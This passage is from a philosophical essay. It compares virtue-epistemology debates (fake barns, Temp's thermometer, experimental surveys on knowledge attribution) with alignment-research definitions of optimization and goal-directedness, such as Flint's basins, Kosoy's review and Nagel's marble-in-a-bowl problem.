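The archer also shows that the two debates involve different kinds of robustness. Sosa requires success in normal conditions, while Flint requires recovery from disturbances. Once an arrow has left the bow, nothing brings it back if the wind moves it. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint says the same of a satellite, which has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a push. So Sosa would call a perfect shot in still air apt, even though it lacks the ability to recover in flight that Flint looks for. An archer who keeps shooting until she hits would satisfy Flint, as would an arrow that could steer. If a steerable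 arrow corrected for the first gust by itself, the hit would manifest a competence, but some of the credit would belong to whoever built the arrow.

### Can a single run be tested?

Flint's test gives the wrong result if we apply it to a single run by keeping the run's events fixed and changing the estimate along the way. If the memory error is a fixed part of the run, it replaces any estimate with 1.41421356. The frozen run would then recover even from an estimate of 30, which sends the working loop off to ever larger numbers, so the lucky run would count as the more robust of the two. The test only works if we count the error as something that happened to the system and not as part of it, but that is most of what we wanted to use the test to decide.

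A companion *Draft* to Altair's introduction, on tools for measuring optimization, considers measuring the robustness of a single state by how sharply the system's later success changes when the state changes slightly. The draft then turns to a probability distribution over states, since we care about robustness because we don't know what disturbances will occur. That is sensible, but it means judging the system again.

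Another possible test is whether the system was still an optimizing system when it reached the target. Flint observes that a robot moving a vase may cope with many disturbances to the vase, yet stop working after a small disturbance to the robot. Freezing the loop is like disturbing the robot. Flint says that a system pushed beyond the rim of its basin "dies", and by that standard the program was dead before the memory error supplied the answer. The test gives the right result for the frozen run, but it fails if the loop is still working normally when the error writes in 1.41421356. In that case the system is an optimizing system throughout and would have reached the answer anyway, but the error supplied it first.

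A better test is to check each step. The update rule changes an estimate of 3 to 2.916, so the loop can't have produced a jump from 3 to 1.41421356. Anyone with a record of the estimates can check this without running the program again. The table applies both tests to four runs, each starting from an estimate of 3.

| What happens next | Is the loop working on arrival? | Do the loop's own steps reach the answer? |
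| --- | --- | --- |
| The loop brings the estimate down | Yes | Yes |
| The loop freezes and an error writes in the answer | No | No |
| The loop works, but an error writes in the answer first | Yes | No |
| An error writes in 1.5 and the loop finishes | Yes | Yes, from 1.5 |

Following the steps also gives the right results outside computing. The path from the field to Roddy's belief runs through the rock, not the sheep. The path from Watson's competence to the truth of his belief runs through Holmes's boot. For the square-root program at least, a success manifests an ability exactly when the steps that make up the ability are the ones that reach the target.

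It requires knowing the target and which steps are the system's own, and a record of one run supplies neither. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* warns that someone could call any outcome the target afterwards. As for the steps, the square-root program has a single line of code that changes the estimate, so any other change must come from outside. Nobody can yet separate a shepherd's or a large neural network's own steps from outside changes so cleanly.

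The last run in the table is harder to judge because the error and the loop both contribute. The error moves the estimate from 3 to 1.5, which is about 95% of the distance to the answer. The loop would have covered that distance in about 120 passes, and it needs nearly 1,160 more to get from 1.5 to the answer at full precision. The success is therefore almost all luck if measured by distance, but about nine-tenths due to the loop if measured by passes. According to *Epistemic Explanations*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a more recent book by Sosa, he now says that an achievement must reach its end "sufficiently through competence". Applying that to this run requires choosing between distance and passes, and then deciding how much is sufficient.

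## One real barn among façades: skill that could easily have failed

Barney is driving through the countryside. He stops opposite a barn, looks at it in good light and correctly believes that it is a barn. But nearly everything else in the district that looks like a barn is a façade with nothing behind it, and he could not have told the difference from the road. Alvin Goldman published this case in 1976, and Pritchard notes that Goldman credited it to Carl Ginet. Many philosophers say that Barney doesn't know he is looking at a barn.

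Barney's belief is about the barn he sees, and he forms it through ordinary eyesight. Nothing goes wrong in that process, whereas the archer's arrow went off course and Roddy the shepherd was looking at a rock. Barney's luck is environmental, because he happened to stop at the one place in the district where he would judge correctly by sight.

Barney's belief is still unsafe, because he could easily have stopped a field earlier, looked at a façade, and believed it was a barn. The building he did look at could not easily have been a façade, since it may have stood there for a century. To call his belief unsafe, we therefore have to also count the other beliefs he could easily have formed in the same way, as with Mathema and the broken calculator.

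### Does Barney know?

Pritchard denies that Barney knows he is looking at a barn, and uses the case against the view that knowing is being right because of one's ability. Kelp's *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology* (2011) sets out the argument with an archer, Archie, who picks a target at random and hits it in the centre. Unknown to Archie, someone has fitted every other target with a force field that would have repelled his arrow. Pritchard holds that the hit is still Archie's achievement, because his skill produced it and the force fields had no effect on it. Barney's case has the same structure, so his skill must also have produced his true belief. If he still lacks knowledge, being right because of one's ability isn't enough for knowledge.

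Sosa replies that Barney does know, in a sense. He distinguishes *animal knowledge*, which is apt belief, from *reflective knowledge*, which also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. Barney's eyesight gives him animal knowledge of the barn. He may also believe, correctly, that his eyes are serving him well here, but he would have believed the same in front of a façade. Sosa therefore doesn't credit the truth of this second belief to Barney's ability to judge when they are. On this view, Barney lacks only reflective knowledge, and people are reluctant to say he knows because he lacks it.

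Oddly, nearby façades spoil the aptness of the second belief but not the first. Sosa's later work may avoid the problem. Brogaard reports that by 2021 Sosa had added a higher grade, *securely reflective knowledge*, which requires the person's assessment of her own competence to be safe. Barney's assessment isn't safe, so he falls short of that grade. Brogaard suggests that Sosa requires safety only for the top grade because opinions about the barn case are mixed. John McDowell, for example, seems to allow knowledge in such unsafe conditions.

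Kelp uses everyday cases to answer a possible defence of Sosa, that an odd verdict about a far-fetched case does little harm to a good theory. In one, Liz looks out of her kitchen window and sees her colleague Tony walk past. She has never heard of his identical twin, who is visiting the town for the first time and is just around the corner. In another, Gina, a diamond expert, happens to pick the only real diamond from a handful of stones. The rest are fakes made by a secret new process that her test can't detect. Kelp argues that if Gina knew the stone was real, she would be entitled to tell a buyer so, but it would plainly be unwise to let her. Sosa could say that only reflective knowledge entitles people to inform others. Kelp replies that small children can tell us things before they can think about their own reliability.

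In Kelp's best objection, Gina carries out her test perfectly but has false beliefs about how it works, so she can never have reflective knowledge that a stone is real. She still seems to know that a stone is real when no undetectable fakes exist, but not when her hand is full of them. Sosa has to say that she has animal knowledge without reflective knowledge in both cases. His newer grade of knowledge doesn't help, because she can't reach it in either case. Carter (2023) nevertheless defends a two-level theory in *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, arguing that a single level leaves some problems unsolved however one adjusts it.

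Greco agrees with Pritchard that Barney doesn't know, but thinks the ability condition can explain why. He holds that abilities are relative to an environment and conditions. A person has the ability to get a result if she would get it at a high rate in similar situations with the same environment and conditions. In Carter's example, you may be able to see a wall's colour in an ordinary room but not in a house of illusions. Similarly, Barney can recognise barns at home but not in the façade district, so his correct belief there can't be due to that ability.

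Pritchard replies first that we normally relate abilities only to broad kinds of environment. It would be unfair to test a pianist underwater, but she uses the same ability outdoors on a sunny day as she does indoors, even if there is more noise. His second reply is that a nearby danger doesn't change the ability. Suppose the pianist is playing in a room surrounded by water, and the walls could give way at any moment. She is plainly using her ordinary ability to play, even though she could very easily have been underwater. In the same way, Barney is using his ordinary ability to recognize barns, even though he could very easily have been looking at a façade.

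The pianist is a convincing example of someone using an ordinary ability in a precarious place. But anyone booking her to play in that room next week should find out whether the walls will hold, and Greco could say that we usually judge knowledge with a similar purpose in mind. According to Kelp, Greco thinks the relevant environment depends on our purposes and on the kind of ability. We ignore sabotaged targets that an archer didn't aim at when we judge his skill, but we care whether a source of information stays reliable when there are misleading things nearby.

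This gives Greco both verdicts he wants, but it makes them depend on who is asking, as his account of salience did with the coach and the meteorologist. A captain who needs an archer to hit every target on the range would have to count the force fields against Archie.

### Moving the façades

In *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, Gendler and Hawthorne (2005) vary the case and show that the verdict on whether the subject knows can change with where the fakes are placed. They suggest that the concept of knowledge, before certain philosophical traditions shaped it, may never have supported a "stable negative verdict" even on the original case.

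How lucky Barney seems depends on how easily he could have looked at a façade instead of the real barn. Suppose all the façades stand along a side road. If Barney nearly took that road but changed his mind when he saw a sign for ice cream, he seems lucky to have been right. If he had no reason to take it, he seems less lucky, and if the façades are in another country, they hardly seem to matter. A façade ten metres away behind a high hedge is close, but Barney may have had almost no chance of looking at it.

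Barney's chance of being right depends greatly on the area we consider. Suppose a country has 900 buildings that look like barns, and nine of them are façades. All nine are in Barney's district, which has only one real barn. He takes everything that looks like a barn to be one, and he is equally likely to stop at any of these buildings in the area we consider.

| Where he might have stopped | Buildings that look like barns | Façades | How often he would be right |
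| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only where he did stop | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| His district | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| His district and its neighbours | 100 | 9 | 91% |
| The whole country | 900 | 9 | 99% |

Barney's eyesight is the same in every row, but as the area widens his success rate falls from 100% to 10%, then rises again as more real barns are included. A wider area is therefore not always a stricter test. On Greco's account, Barney can recognise barns in the country but not in the district, although the district he is in is part of the country.

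On Pritchard's account, we tolerate no error in situations very close to the actual one, and become gradually more tolerant as more would have to change for the error to occur. Nine façades just down the road therefore matter much more than nine at the other end of the country, whereas a simple average over the country would count them equally. This sensibly avoids a sharp boundary, but it still requires a measure of closeness and a rate at which tolerance grows. The façade behind the hedge shows that the measure can't be physical distance.

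### What people say about the case

Philosophers disagree about Barney, so researchers have put similar cases to other people. For *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (2014), Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues recruited 234 people in public places, including parks in New York City. The participants read about Gerald, who is driving with his son through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the houses. The townspeople have put up façades to keep the tourists coming. Gerald points out a cow, and then a real house that survived.

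Each participant rated, from 0 to 6, whether Gerald knew that he had seen either the cow or the house. In some versions he had just arrived and had not yet come across any façades, while in others he had already come across many. The researchers analysed the answers of the 169 people who agreed both that Gerald had seen the cow or house and that he thought he had.

| Average rating, from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows") | No façades encountered yet | Many façades encountered |
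| --- | --- | --- |
| The cow | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| The house | 4.11 | 4.51 |

People were less willing to say that Gerald knew about the house, but their average ratings were still above the midpoint. The number of façades he had already encountered made no significant difference. Both versions put Gerald in the same district and differed only in his journey so far, so this result doesn't show that people are indifferent to how many façades are nearby. Testing that would require varying the number of façades in the district.

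Colaço and colleagues also found a large difference by age. Participants over 30 gave the house an average of 3.64 and the cow 5.34, while younger ones rated the two almost the same, at 4.89 and 4.93. Later studies have not found this pattern. In *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021) gave the version with many façades to 395 people online, after excluding anyone who had a philosophy degree or had heard of Gettier cases. About 66% said Gerald knew he had seen a house. Age made no difference, but 72.2% of women said he knew, compared with 59.8% of men.

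Bergenholtz and colleagues showed some participants a picture as well as the text. With the picture, 91.4% correctly answered that Gerald had seen a real house, compared with 75.6% with the text alone. The picture didn't significantly change how many people said that he knew, so confusion about the story probably doesn't explain their answers.

They did find that people were more likely to say Gerald knew if they held a subjective view of knowledge, roughly that it depends on how things look to the believer. Some participants may therefore have meant only that Gerald was sure. That can't be the whole explanation, because most people refuse to say that someone knows something false, however reasonable the belief.

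*Knowledge and Luck* (Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw, 2015) included false beliefs of that kind as a comparison. In its first experiment, 135 people read about Darrel, an ecologist who sees an animal with red markings through his binoculars and notes that there is at least one red speckled ground squirrel in the zone. In some versions, prairie dogs with similar markings have begun to invade the park. When the story mentioned no prairie dogs, 81% said that Darrel knew. When prairie dogs were present but he was looking at a squirrel, 67% said that he knew, a difference that was not statistically significant. When he was looking at a prairie dog, 16% said that he knew.

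This story differs slightly from the barn case. Darrel could easily have picked a prairie dog instead of a squirrel, but the squirrels in his zone had failed to drive all the prairie dogs away, which suggests that there were several squirrels there. If so, his note about the zone would probably have been true even if he had been looking at a prairie dog.

The fourth experiment in *Knowledge and Luck* avoids this problem. Its 813 participants each read one of seven stories about Emma, who buys a stone from a jewellery display, puts it in her pocket and leaves the shop. They judged whether she knew, as she left, that she had a diamond in her pocket.

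| What happens before Emma leaves | Share who say that she knows |
| --- | --- |
| She buys a diamond and nothing else happens | 90% |
| A skilled thief tries to steal the diamond and fails | 83% |
| The thief steals it, but someone slips another diamond into her pocket | 55% |
| She bought a fake, and nothing else happens | 12% |

Emma's belief was unsafe when the thief failed, yet most people still said she knew. They were much less willing to say so when the theft succeeded and a second diamond made her belief true. Ordinary judgements therefore seem to follow something like Pritchard's distinction between environmental and intervening luck, but people treat environmental luck as mostly harmless.

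Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested the squirrel story and two others about counterfeit objects in a large multinational study, and found that people were less likely to attribute knowledge when the belief was true only by luck. The size of the effect varied between stories, perhaps because of details unrelated to knowledge, such as what the main character is like. It was smallest for the squirrel story, where it was about the same size as in the original experiment. The original sample was probably too small to establish a difference of that size.

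Nearby fakes make people somewhat less willing to say that someone knows, but in these experiments most people say it anyway. Pritchard's argument against defining knowledge as success through ability starts from the judgement that Barney doesn't know. A majority can be wrong about what knowledge requires, but he can't present that judgement as obvious to every English speaker. Gina's diamond gives him a better starting point, because a buyer would have a clear reason not to take her word for it.

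### A tightrope walker in the wind

Alignment researchers face a similar question about an agent whose skill works only as long as nothing disturbs it. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint grades a system's robustness by the number of dimensions along which one can disturb it without changing where it tends to go, and by how large a disturbance it can absorb along them. A self-driving car may still reach its destination if someone moves it to another part of the road, but not if someone alters the memory that holds critical parts of its code.

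A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley illustrates the grading. The ball still gets there if someone changes its position or speed, but not if someone turns it into a cube. Flint counts the system as more robust if it also includes a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that blocks the slope. He concludes that optimization is a matter of degree. But a tiny change to the robot could disable it, as with the robot and the vase, whereas few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling.

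A tightrope walker would score low on both of Flint's measures. She gets across because of years of practice, yet a gust, a wet patch on the wire or a startled pigeon could bring her down. Suppose that she can recover from any sideways push of up to 9.9 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, and that anything stronger makes her fall. On a calm day she meets one push per crossing, equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 10 newtons. On a windy day it may have any strength from 0 to 99. Her chances of getting across are

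calm day: 9.9 / 10 = 99%

windy day: 9.9 / 99 = 10%.

Her ability is the same on both days. If we judge her over the calm range, she is an expert who almost never fails, but if we judge her over the windy range, she almost always fails.

Adding dimensions can have the same effect as making the pushes stronger. Suppose 229 different things disturb her on every crossing, and she has an independent 99% chance of coping with each. Her chance of coping with all of them is 0.99^229, which is again about 10%. Someone who tested one disturbance at a time would find her reliable against each one and might be surprised when she fell.

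Flint's approach also applies to Barney, though Flint doesn't discuss him. We can treat Barney and his district as a single system whose target set is the states in which he is right about the building in front of him. If we move him one field along the road, he mistakes a façade for a barn, and nothing corrects him, so the system is hardly an optimizing system. If he habitually walked round the back of every apparent barn, he would recover from the same disturbance within a minute or two.

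This judgement is about Barney and the district together, so it doesn't show whether the risk of error comes from his eyesight or from the façades. Greco's relative abilities are similar, because a person can lose one by driving into a district full of façades, without changing in any way. We also want to be able to say separately that Pritchard's pianist plays well and that the room she is in is dangerous, and both approaches leave this out.

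### Choosing a range

Both percentages for the tightrope walker are correct, and so are all four for Barney. We have to choose which disturbances to count before we can say whether the walker is reliable, and which buildings to count before we can say whether Barney is. This raises the question of whether anything makes one choice better than another.

One option is to count only normal conditions when assessing a skill. This fits how we talk about abilities, since we don't judge pianists by how they would play underwater. But it doesn't help much with Barney, because façades are abnormal in the country as a whole but normal in his district. We would first have to decide whether the country or the district sets the standard.

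Another option is to weight disturbances by how likely they are. The tightrope walker could use weather records to estimate her chance of crossing tomorrow. But her estimate may depend on whether she uses records for the whole year, for December, or for December afternoons. Likelihood is also the wrong measure if someone is trying to make her fall, because an opponent will choose the push that works. People don't seem to judge risk by likelihood alone. Pritchard cites psychological research in which people judged an event riskier if little would have had to change for it to happen, even when they knew it was no more probable than another event.

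A more promising approach is to ask what the judgement is for. Pritchard borrows a story from Edward Craig about an imaginary society that has no concept of knowledge. Its members would find it useful to identify good informants, such as John, who lives on a hill and can see what is happening in the valley. At first they would care only about problems that John actually faces, such as fog. Pritchard thinks the concept would later widen to take account of errors that could easily have happened but didn't.

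People who rely on Barney may not know which building he is facing, which is a reason to count some façades he never looked at. Someone who has heard about the façades but can't tell which barn is real should take the 10% into account, but someone who has been round the back of this barn doesn't need to. On this view, the range should include the situations that the person relying on the agent can't rule out.

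That is a good rule for deciding whom to trust, but it doesn't quite explain why so many philosophers say that Barney lacks knowledge. They know from the example that he is looking at the real barn, and they still count the façades against him. Pritchard's stretched concept allows for this, since it has to serve people with different information. But Craig's account doesn't settle how far to stretch the concept, and the answer would depend on the purpose.

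The same rule suits an engineer better. To find out whether a self-driving car will reach its destination, she should consider the roads, weather and faults that she can't rule out where people will use it. She learns little from a 99% success rate on the test track if those conditions are very different. In the review beneath *The ground of optimization*, the reviewer similarly argues that an agent must be able to steer a whole class of universes towards an outcome, without knowing in advance which one it is in. This definition requires an agent to succeed across a range of conditions, but someone still has to choose which universes belong to the class.

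Virtue epistemologists can avoid some of the difficulty by no longer requiring reliability for knowledge, as Turri does, partly because of experiments on how people attribute knowledge. If he is right, Barney's 10% success rate in the district doesn't by itself prevent him from knowing, and his knowledge depends instead on whether his ability produced this particular success. Flint can't do the same, because his definition is about what a system tends to do, and a tendency has to hold over some range.

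But he treats robustness as a matter of degree, so he doesn't need a single range. An engineer could report how often the system succeeds as the disturbances get larger or more numerous, and others could look up the conditions that concern them. For the tightrope walker, this would be a curve that stays at 100% until the strongest possible push reaches 9.9 newtons and then falls. A similar curve for Barney would drop sharply at the edge of the first field and recover further out. It would fully describe how reliable he is, but a passer-by who asks him whether a particular building is a barn would still have to decide whether to believe him.

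## A broken thermometer and a ball in a valley: reliable success without ability

Barney has good eyesight but could easily have been wrong. Pritchard also describes Temp, whose beliefs could not easily have been false, though not because of any ability of his. Temp checks the temperature of his room on a broken thermometer, whose reading drifts at random within a certain range. Whenever he looks at it, a hidden helper uses the thermostat to make the room's temperature match the reading. Temp suspects nothing, and every belief he forms this way is true.

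His beliefs are safe, since the helper would also be at work in any similar situation. Yet Pritchard thinks Temp clearly doesn't know the temperature, even if he has good reasons to trust the thermometer. In Pritchard's view, Temp's beliefs have the wrong "direction of fit" with the facts. A belief formed by reading a working thermometer follows the temperature of the room, but Temp's helper changes the temperature of the room to match the thermometer, and so to match what Temp is about to believe.

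Suppose a working thermometer and Temp's broken one both show 19, 22 and 20 degrees on three mornings, and both rooms are at exactly those temperatures. Nobody could tell from these records which room had the helper. Adding what would have happened on other mornings wouldn't help, because the readings would match the temperatures then too. Safety requires beliefs to match facts across a range of situations, but they can match whether the beliefs follow the facts or the facts follow the beliefs. Pritchard concludes that no condition about nearby possibilities can capture ability.

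He adds in a note that Temp's beliefs are sensitive as well as safe, which is less convincing. Suppose the thermometer shows 20 and the room is at 20. If the room had been at 18 because the thermometer showed 18, Temp would have believed 18, but if it had been at 18 because the helper's hand slipped, Temp would still have believed 20. Philosophers usually assess such claims by keeping earlier events as they were, as in the second case, and this makes Temp's belief insensitive. Requiring sensitivity instead of ability would not help much, though, because it would also rule out Ernie's knowledge that his rubbish is in the basement.

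It also fails to exclude Alvin, a character Pritchard takes from Alvin Plantinga. Alvin has a kind of brain lesion that, among other effects, makes people believe they have a brain lesion. His belief is bound to be true, and he would not have held it without the lesion, but he doesn't know that he has one.

Alvin's belief follows the fact, which is the right direction of fit, so something else must be wrong with it. Pritchard says it is true despite Alvin's cognitive abilities, not because of them. He requires an ability to fit in with the person's other ways of forming beliefs, and a lesion that simply produces a belief doesn't meet this requirement. He contrasts Alvin with a chicken-sexer, who reliably tells male chicks from female ones but can't say how. Her gift counts as an ability because it works together with her other ways of forming beliefs. If she could see by other means that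 two chicks were exactly alike, Pritchard thinks, nobody would be tempted to say she knew they differed in sex. The ability condition therefore contains at least two requirements. The one about direction of fit is fairly clear, but Pritchard doesn't specify how well an ability must fit in with the person's other ways of forming beliefs.

### Two conditions for knowledge

Pritchard's own theory, *anti-luck virtue epistemology*, has a condition for each of his two intuitions. A person knows something if and only if she has a safe true belief about it that is the product of her relevant cognitive abilities, so that her safe success is to a significant degree creditable to her. "To a significant degree" is weaker than "primarily", so the theory allows for knowledge that people owe largely to others.

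The theory needs both conditions only if neither guarantees the other. Carter calls this the independence thesis in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*. If it is true, all four combinations are possible.

| Believer | Is the belief safe? | Is it a product of ability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ernie, if the rubbish chute is sound | Yes | Yes |
| Temp and Alvin | Yes | No |
| Edmund, Roddy and Barney | No | Yes |
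| Steff, who predicts rain by shaking a snow globe | No | No |

Carter, who gives the example of Steff, agrees that a belief can be safe without being a product of ability. His example is a version of the Temp case in which an implanted thermometer puts correct beliefs directly into Temp's mind. But he denies that the case of Barney shows the reverse, that a belief can be a product of ability without being safe.

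His argument depends on a distinction between two successes, that Barney *has* a true belief and that the belief he has *is true*. Emma, a student in one of Carter's examples, learns an obscure fact about Napoleon only because a computer error put her in a better history class. She was lucky to have this true belief, but given how she learned it, she wasn't lucky that it was true, so she knows it. Since luck threatens knowledge only when it explains why the belief is true, Carter argues that we should also credit ability only with the belief's being true.

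He then proposes holding fixed everything that a person's ability contributed and checking what happens in nearby situations. If the attempt fails in most of them, the success is not primarily creditable to the ability. Phil, a skilled golfer, hits a ball into the hole from 300 yards. His skill explains why the ball landed near the hole, but not why it went in, since an equally good shot would usually have stopped somewhere nearby. Similarly, Barney's eyesight would usually have given him a false belief in that district, so it doesn't explain why his belief is true. If Carter is right, success through ability already excludes environmental luck.

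The distinction is useful, but the test nearly assumes its conclusion. If a success is creditable only when most nearby attempts succeed, it is unsurprising that creditable beliefs are safe. By this test, Ted Williams also seems to deserve no credit for most of his hits. And the test concerns what is *primarily* creditable to ability, whereas Pritchard's condition requires only a significant degree of credit. Edmund's reasoning may still meet that weaker condition even though his belief is unsafe. Carter's argument is more effective against Pritchard's case against Sosa and Greco, because it suggests that a strong enough ability condition could exclude Barney without a safety condition.

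### Whom to rely on

Pritchard also tries to explain why a concept of knowledge would have two conditions. He returns to Craig's imaginary society, whose members want to identify good informants, and argues that "reliable informant" can mean either someone with a reliable ability or someone others can rely on.

A man wrongly believes that he is clairvoyant. His powerful wife wants him to keep believing it, so she makes his predictions come true when she can, and she can fix any horse race. Anyone who knows this can safely bet on the horse he names, although he has no ability to predict races. Conversely, suppose a man can reliably recognise barns and is in an ordinary district, but a normally trustworthy source has falsely told you that the district is full of barn façades. If you can't disprove this, you can't rely on him, even though nothing is wrong with his ability or his surroundings.

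Pritchard thinks that as people used the concept more widely, it would come to require both kinds of reliability. This explains why one kind can occur without the other, but it is less clear why people looking for informants would care about ability when they can already rely on someone. One reason may be that few of them would know about the wife. A person who saw only a long run of correct predictions might ask the husband about tomorrow's weather, which his wife can't control. If people know that an informant's success comes from his own ability, they can better judge what else to ask him.

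### A ball, a robot and a tree

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint counts a rolling ball and its valley together as an optimizing system. The basin is every position in the valley, and the target set is the lowest point, or several points if the valley has more than one dip.

Gravity and the shape of the valley do the work. If the sides are 5 metres high, a solid ball rolling through the bottom at less than about 8.4 metres per second can't escape, even without friction to slow it. The limit comes from comparing the ball's energy of motion with the energy needed to climb the sides:

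(7/10) × v² = 9.81 × 5, so v ≈ 8.4.

The ball's mass and size don't appear in the formula. Any solid ball would do, whatever its history.

The ball reaches the bottom because of the valley, in roughly the way that Temp's beliefs are true because of the hidden helper. Flint's essay has no example like Temp's, but we can apply his definition to one. We can treat Temp, the thermometer, the helper and the room as a single system whose target set is the states in which Temp is right about the temperature. If someone opens a window, the helper turns up the heating and Temp is right again. This robustness makes the whole an optimizing system, and it also makes Temp's beliefs safe. Pritchard denies that Temp has knowledge because his success isn't due to his own ability. That objection can't be made within Flint's definition, which applies only to the system as a whole.

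Flint places the lone ball at the weak end of a series of optimizing systems and a ball with a capable robot, which is more robust, at the strong end. Such systems also differ in duality and retargetability. *Duality* is how far we can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target while leaving it just as robust. For example, reversing the sign of a few calculations in the robot's memory could make it push the ball to the highest point instead. In general, no change that small would make a lone ball roll somewhere else.

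Retargetability is the closest thing in the essay to an ability condition, because it helps to locate what is steering the system. Someone could change the target in Temp's room by persuading the helper to keep the room five degrees warmer than the thermometer showed. Temp would then be reliably wrong about the temperature. Nothing about Temp would have to change, which suggests that the competence is the helper's.

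A tree is harder to classify. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, even if someone cuts off its branches. Some trees grow a new trunk after being felled. Flint argues that a tree has no separate engine of optimization. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it doesn't make an individual tree grow. The tree's DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell, and damage to the DNA in a few cells would hardly matter. To change the shape of all its leaves, someone would have to alter the DNA in every cell at once, so a tree is harder to retarget than a robot but easier than a ball.

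Yet it seems natural to credit the tree with an ability to regrow. Sosa allows that hearts can perform well. A tree's recovery also depends on its own tissues in a way that the ball's return to the bottom does not depend on the ball. On Flint's scale of robustness, the ball and the tree differ only in degree.

### Is every attractor an optimizer?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, wrote the long review beneath Flint's essay. It won a $200 prize in the *2020 Review*, part of an annual reassessment of old posts on the forum LessWrong. She calls the clause about perturbations redundant. She also objects that the definition isn't new, since it describes an *attractor*, a set of states that a system tends to move towards from many starting points.

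Flint says much the same in the essay, but he makes a slip when he compares the two ideas. He gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that settles into a repeating loop of target states, although he has already said that a satellite doesn't return to its orbit after a push and so isn't an optimizing system. The earlier statement is correct. Such an orbit isn't an attractor, because nearby paths don't converge on it. The clause about perturbations may be redundant for a mathematician, but it is a useful reminder to check whether nearby paths converge.

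Kosoy's more serious objection is that the definition leaves out learning. She sees agency as optimization plus learning, so she requires an agent to succeed in a whole class of universes. She thinks a study of the dangers of optimization that ignored learning would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which tend towards an outcome but call for very different responses than AI does. She also asks for an example of an AI system that optimizes but isn't an agent, because Flint's example of a non-agent is a tree. The square-root program comes closer, though few people would call it AI.

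Kosoy's requirement excludes the ball only if we can specify the target without referring to where the system would go anyway. If the target is "the lowest point nearby", gravity takes the ball there in every valley without the ball learning anything. If the target is wherever someone has planted a flag, the ball reaches only flags that happen to stand at the bottom of a slope, while a robot that can see flags might reach most of them.

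Testing in many environments also rules out Temp, who would soon be wrong in a room without a helper. Alvin would pass, because he has his lesion in every environment and would always be right about it. But Kosoy could still exclude him because he doesn't learn about the lesion from anything he observes.

In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail answers the attractor objection differently. It accepts that attractors are optimizers, but admits that very simple ones are poor examples because people usually care about optimization that is surprising or impressive. It treats agents as the more interesting class. This is a reasonable use of "optimizer", and it means the group doesn't need a reason to exclude the ball. But the group now needs a definition of agents to distinguish the robot from the ball, and calling agents more interesting doesn't provide one.

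### The marble in the bowl

Philosophers of biology met the same problem decades earlier. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, wanted to explain what makes a system goal-directed without assuming that it has a mind or a designer. He used two conditions, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is *plastic* if it reaches an outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, and so stays on course for that outcome. A falcon is both when it finds its prey from anywhere in a field and changes direction as the prey moves. The two conditions are very close to Flint's basin and perturbation range.

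Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of mammals keeping the water content of their blood at about 90%. If it rises, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less, and if it falls, they do the opposite. But a marble in a bowl also meets both conditions, since it reaches the bottom from any side and returns there if someone nudges it.

One could accept that the marble is goal-directed, as Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimizers. Nagel was unwilling to, because nearly every process that settles into equilibrium would then count as goal-directed, and the concept would no longer distinguish anything. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he also argued that physicists can state even classical mechanics in the language of purpose.

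Another option is to call a system goal-directed only if somebody cares where it ends up. Bedau objects that undiscovered forms of life presumably have goals that interest nobody, and that caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal. The same objections apply to Rajcic and Søgaard if they mean that goals themselves depend on the observer, and not only that observers can't measure them objectively.

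Nagel tried to fix this by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. The marble seems to fail this requirement, because its position in the bowl determines the force that pulls it back. But Bedau shows that it is hard to say which variables have to be independent.

| Proposed requirement | Bedau's objection |
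| --- | --- |
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum hanging from a rubber band that stretches with the temperature passes |
| At least two independent forces restore it | A steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it passes |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, since each responds only to the blood |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing ones | Most goal-directed systems fail, because they keep the two in balance |
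| They are independent apart from the balance that the system itself creates | The marble in the bowl passes |

The last requirement is Nagel's own later version. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that control the speed of a steam engine. While the governor is connected, the arms spread as the engine speeds up, and this reduces the steam. Once it is disconnected, any speed is compatible with any position of the arms. No law of nature links the two, so the steady speed must come from how the machine is built. Bedau replies that shattering the bowl has the same effect on the marble, which then no longer returns when pushed. That seems right, since the bowl's sides are part of how its system is built, just as the governor's linkage is.

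Bedau thinks the approach fails because it tries to explain goals without mentioning value. His diagnosis fits kidneys, whose work is good for the animal, better than it fits heat-seeking missiles, which Tugby also counts as goal-directed.

Tugby concentrates on systems that fail to reach their goals. A cat waits at a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. Its behaviour doesn't show whether it is hunting a mouse or a bird, and a definition based on past success may not settle the question. Tugby argues that defining the cat's goal by what it would have done if a mouse had appeared meets the same difficulties as defining fragility by what would happen if someone struck the glass. He therefore explores the idea that goal-directedness is itself a power of certain complex systems. Turri made a similar move when he treated manifestation as basic, and Tugby's idea has the same drawback, since it doesn't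 help anyone recognise the power in an unfamiliar system.

### Simulated creatures that turn away

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, returns to attractors but counts only those far from equilibrium as goals, roughly those that a system can maintain only with a continuing flow of energy. A warm-blooded animal needs food to keep its temperature steady, whereas a marble can lie at the bottom of a bowl forever without energy. He argues that this definition explains plasticity, persistence and *equifinality* (reaching the same end from different beginnings).

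This criterion excludes the marble and keeps Flint's tree, but it is not obviously the right one. A candle flame uses energy and returns to its usual shape after a light puff of air, yet it hardly seems more goal-directed than the marble.

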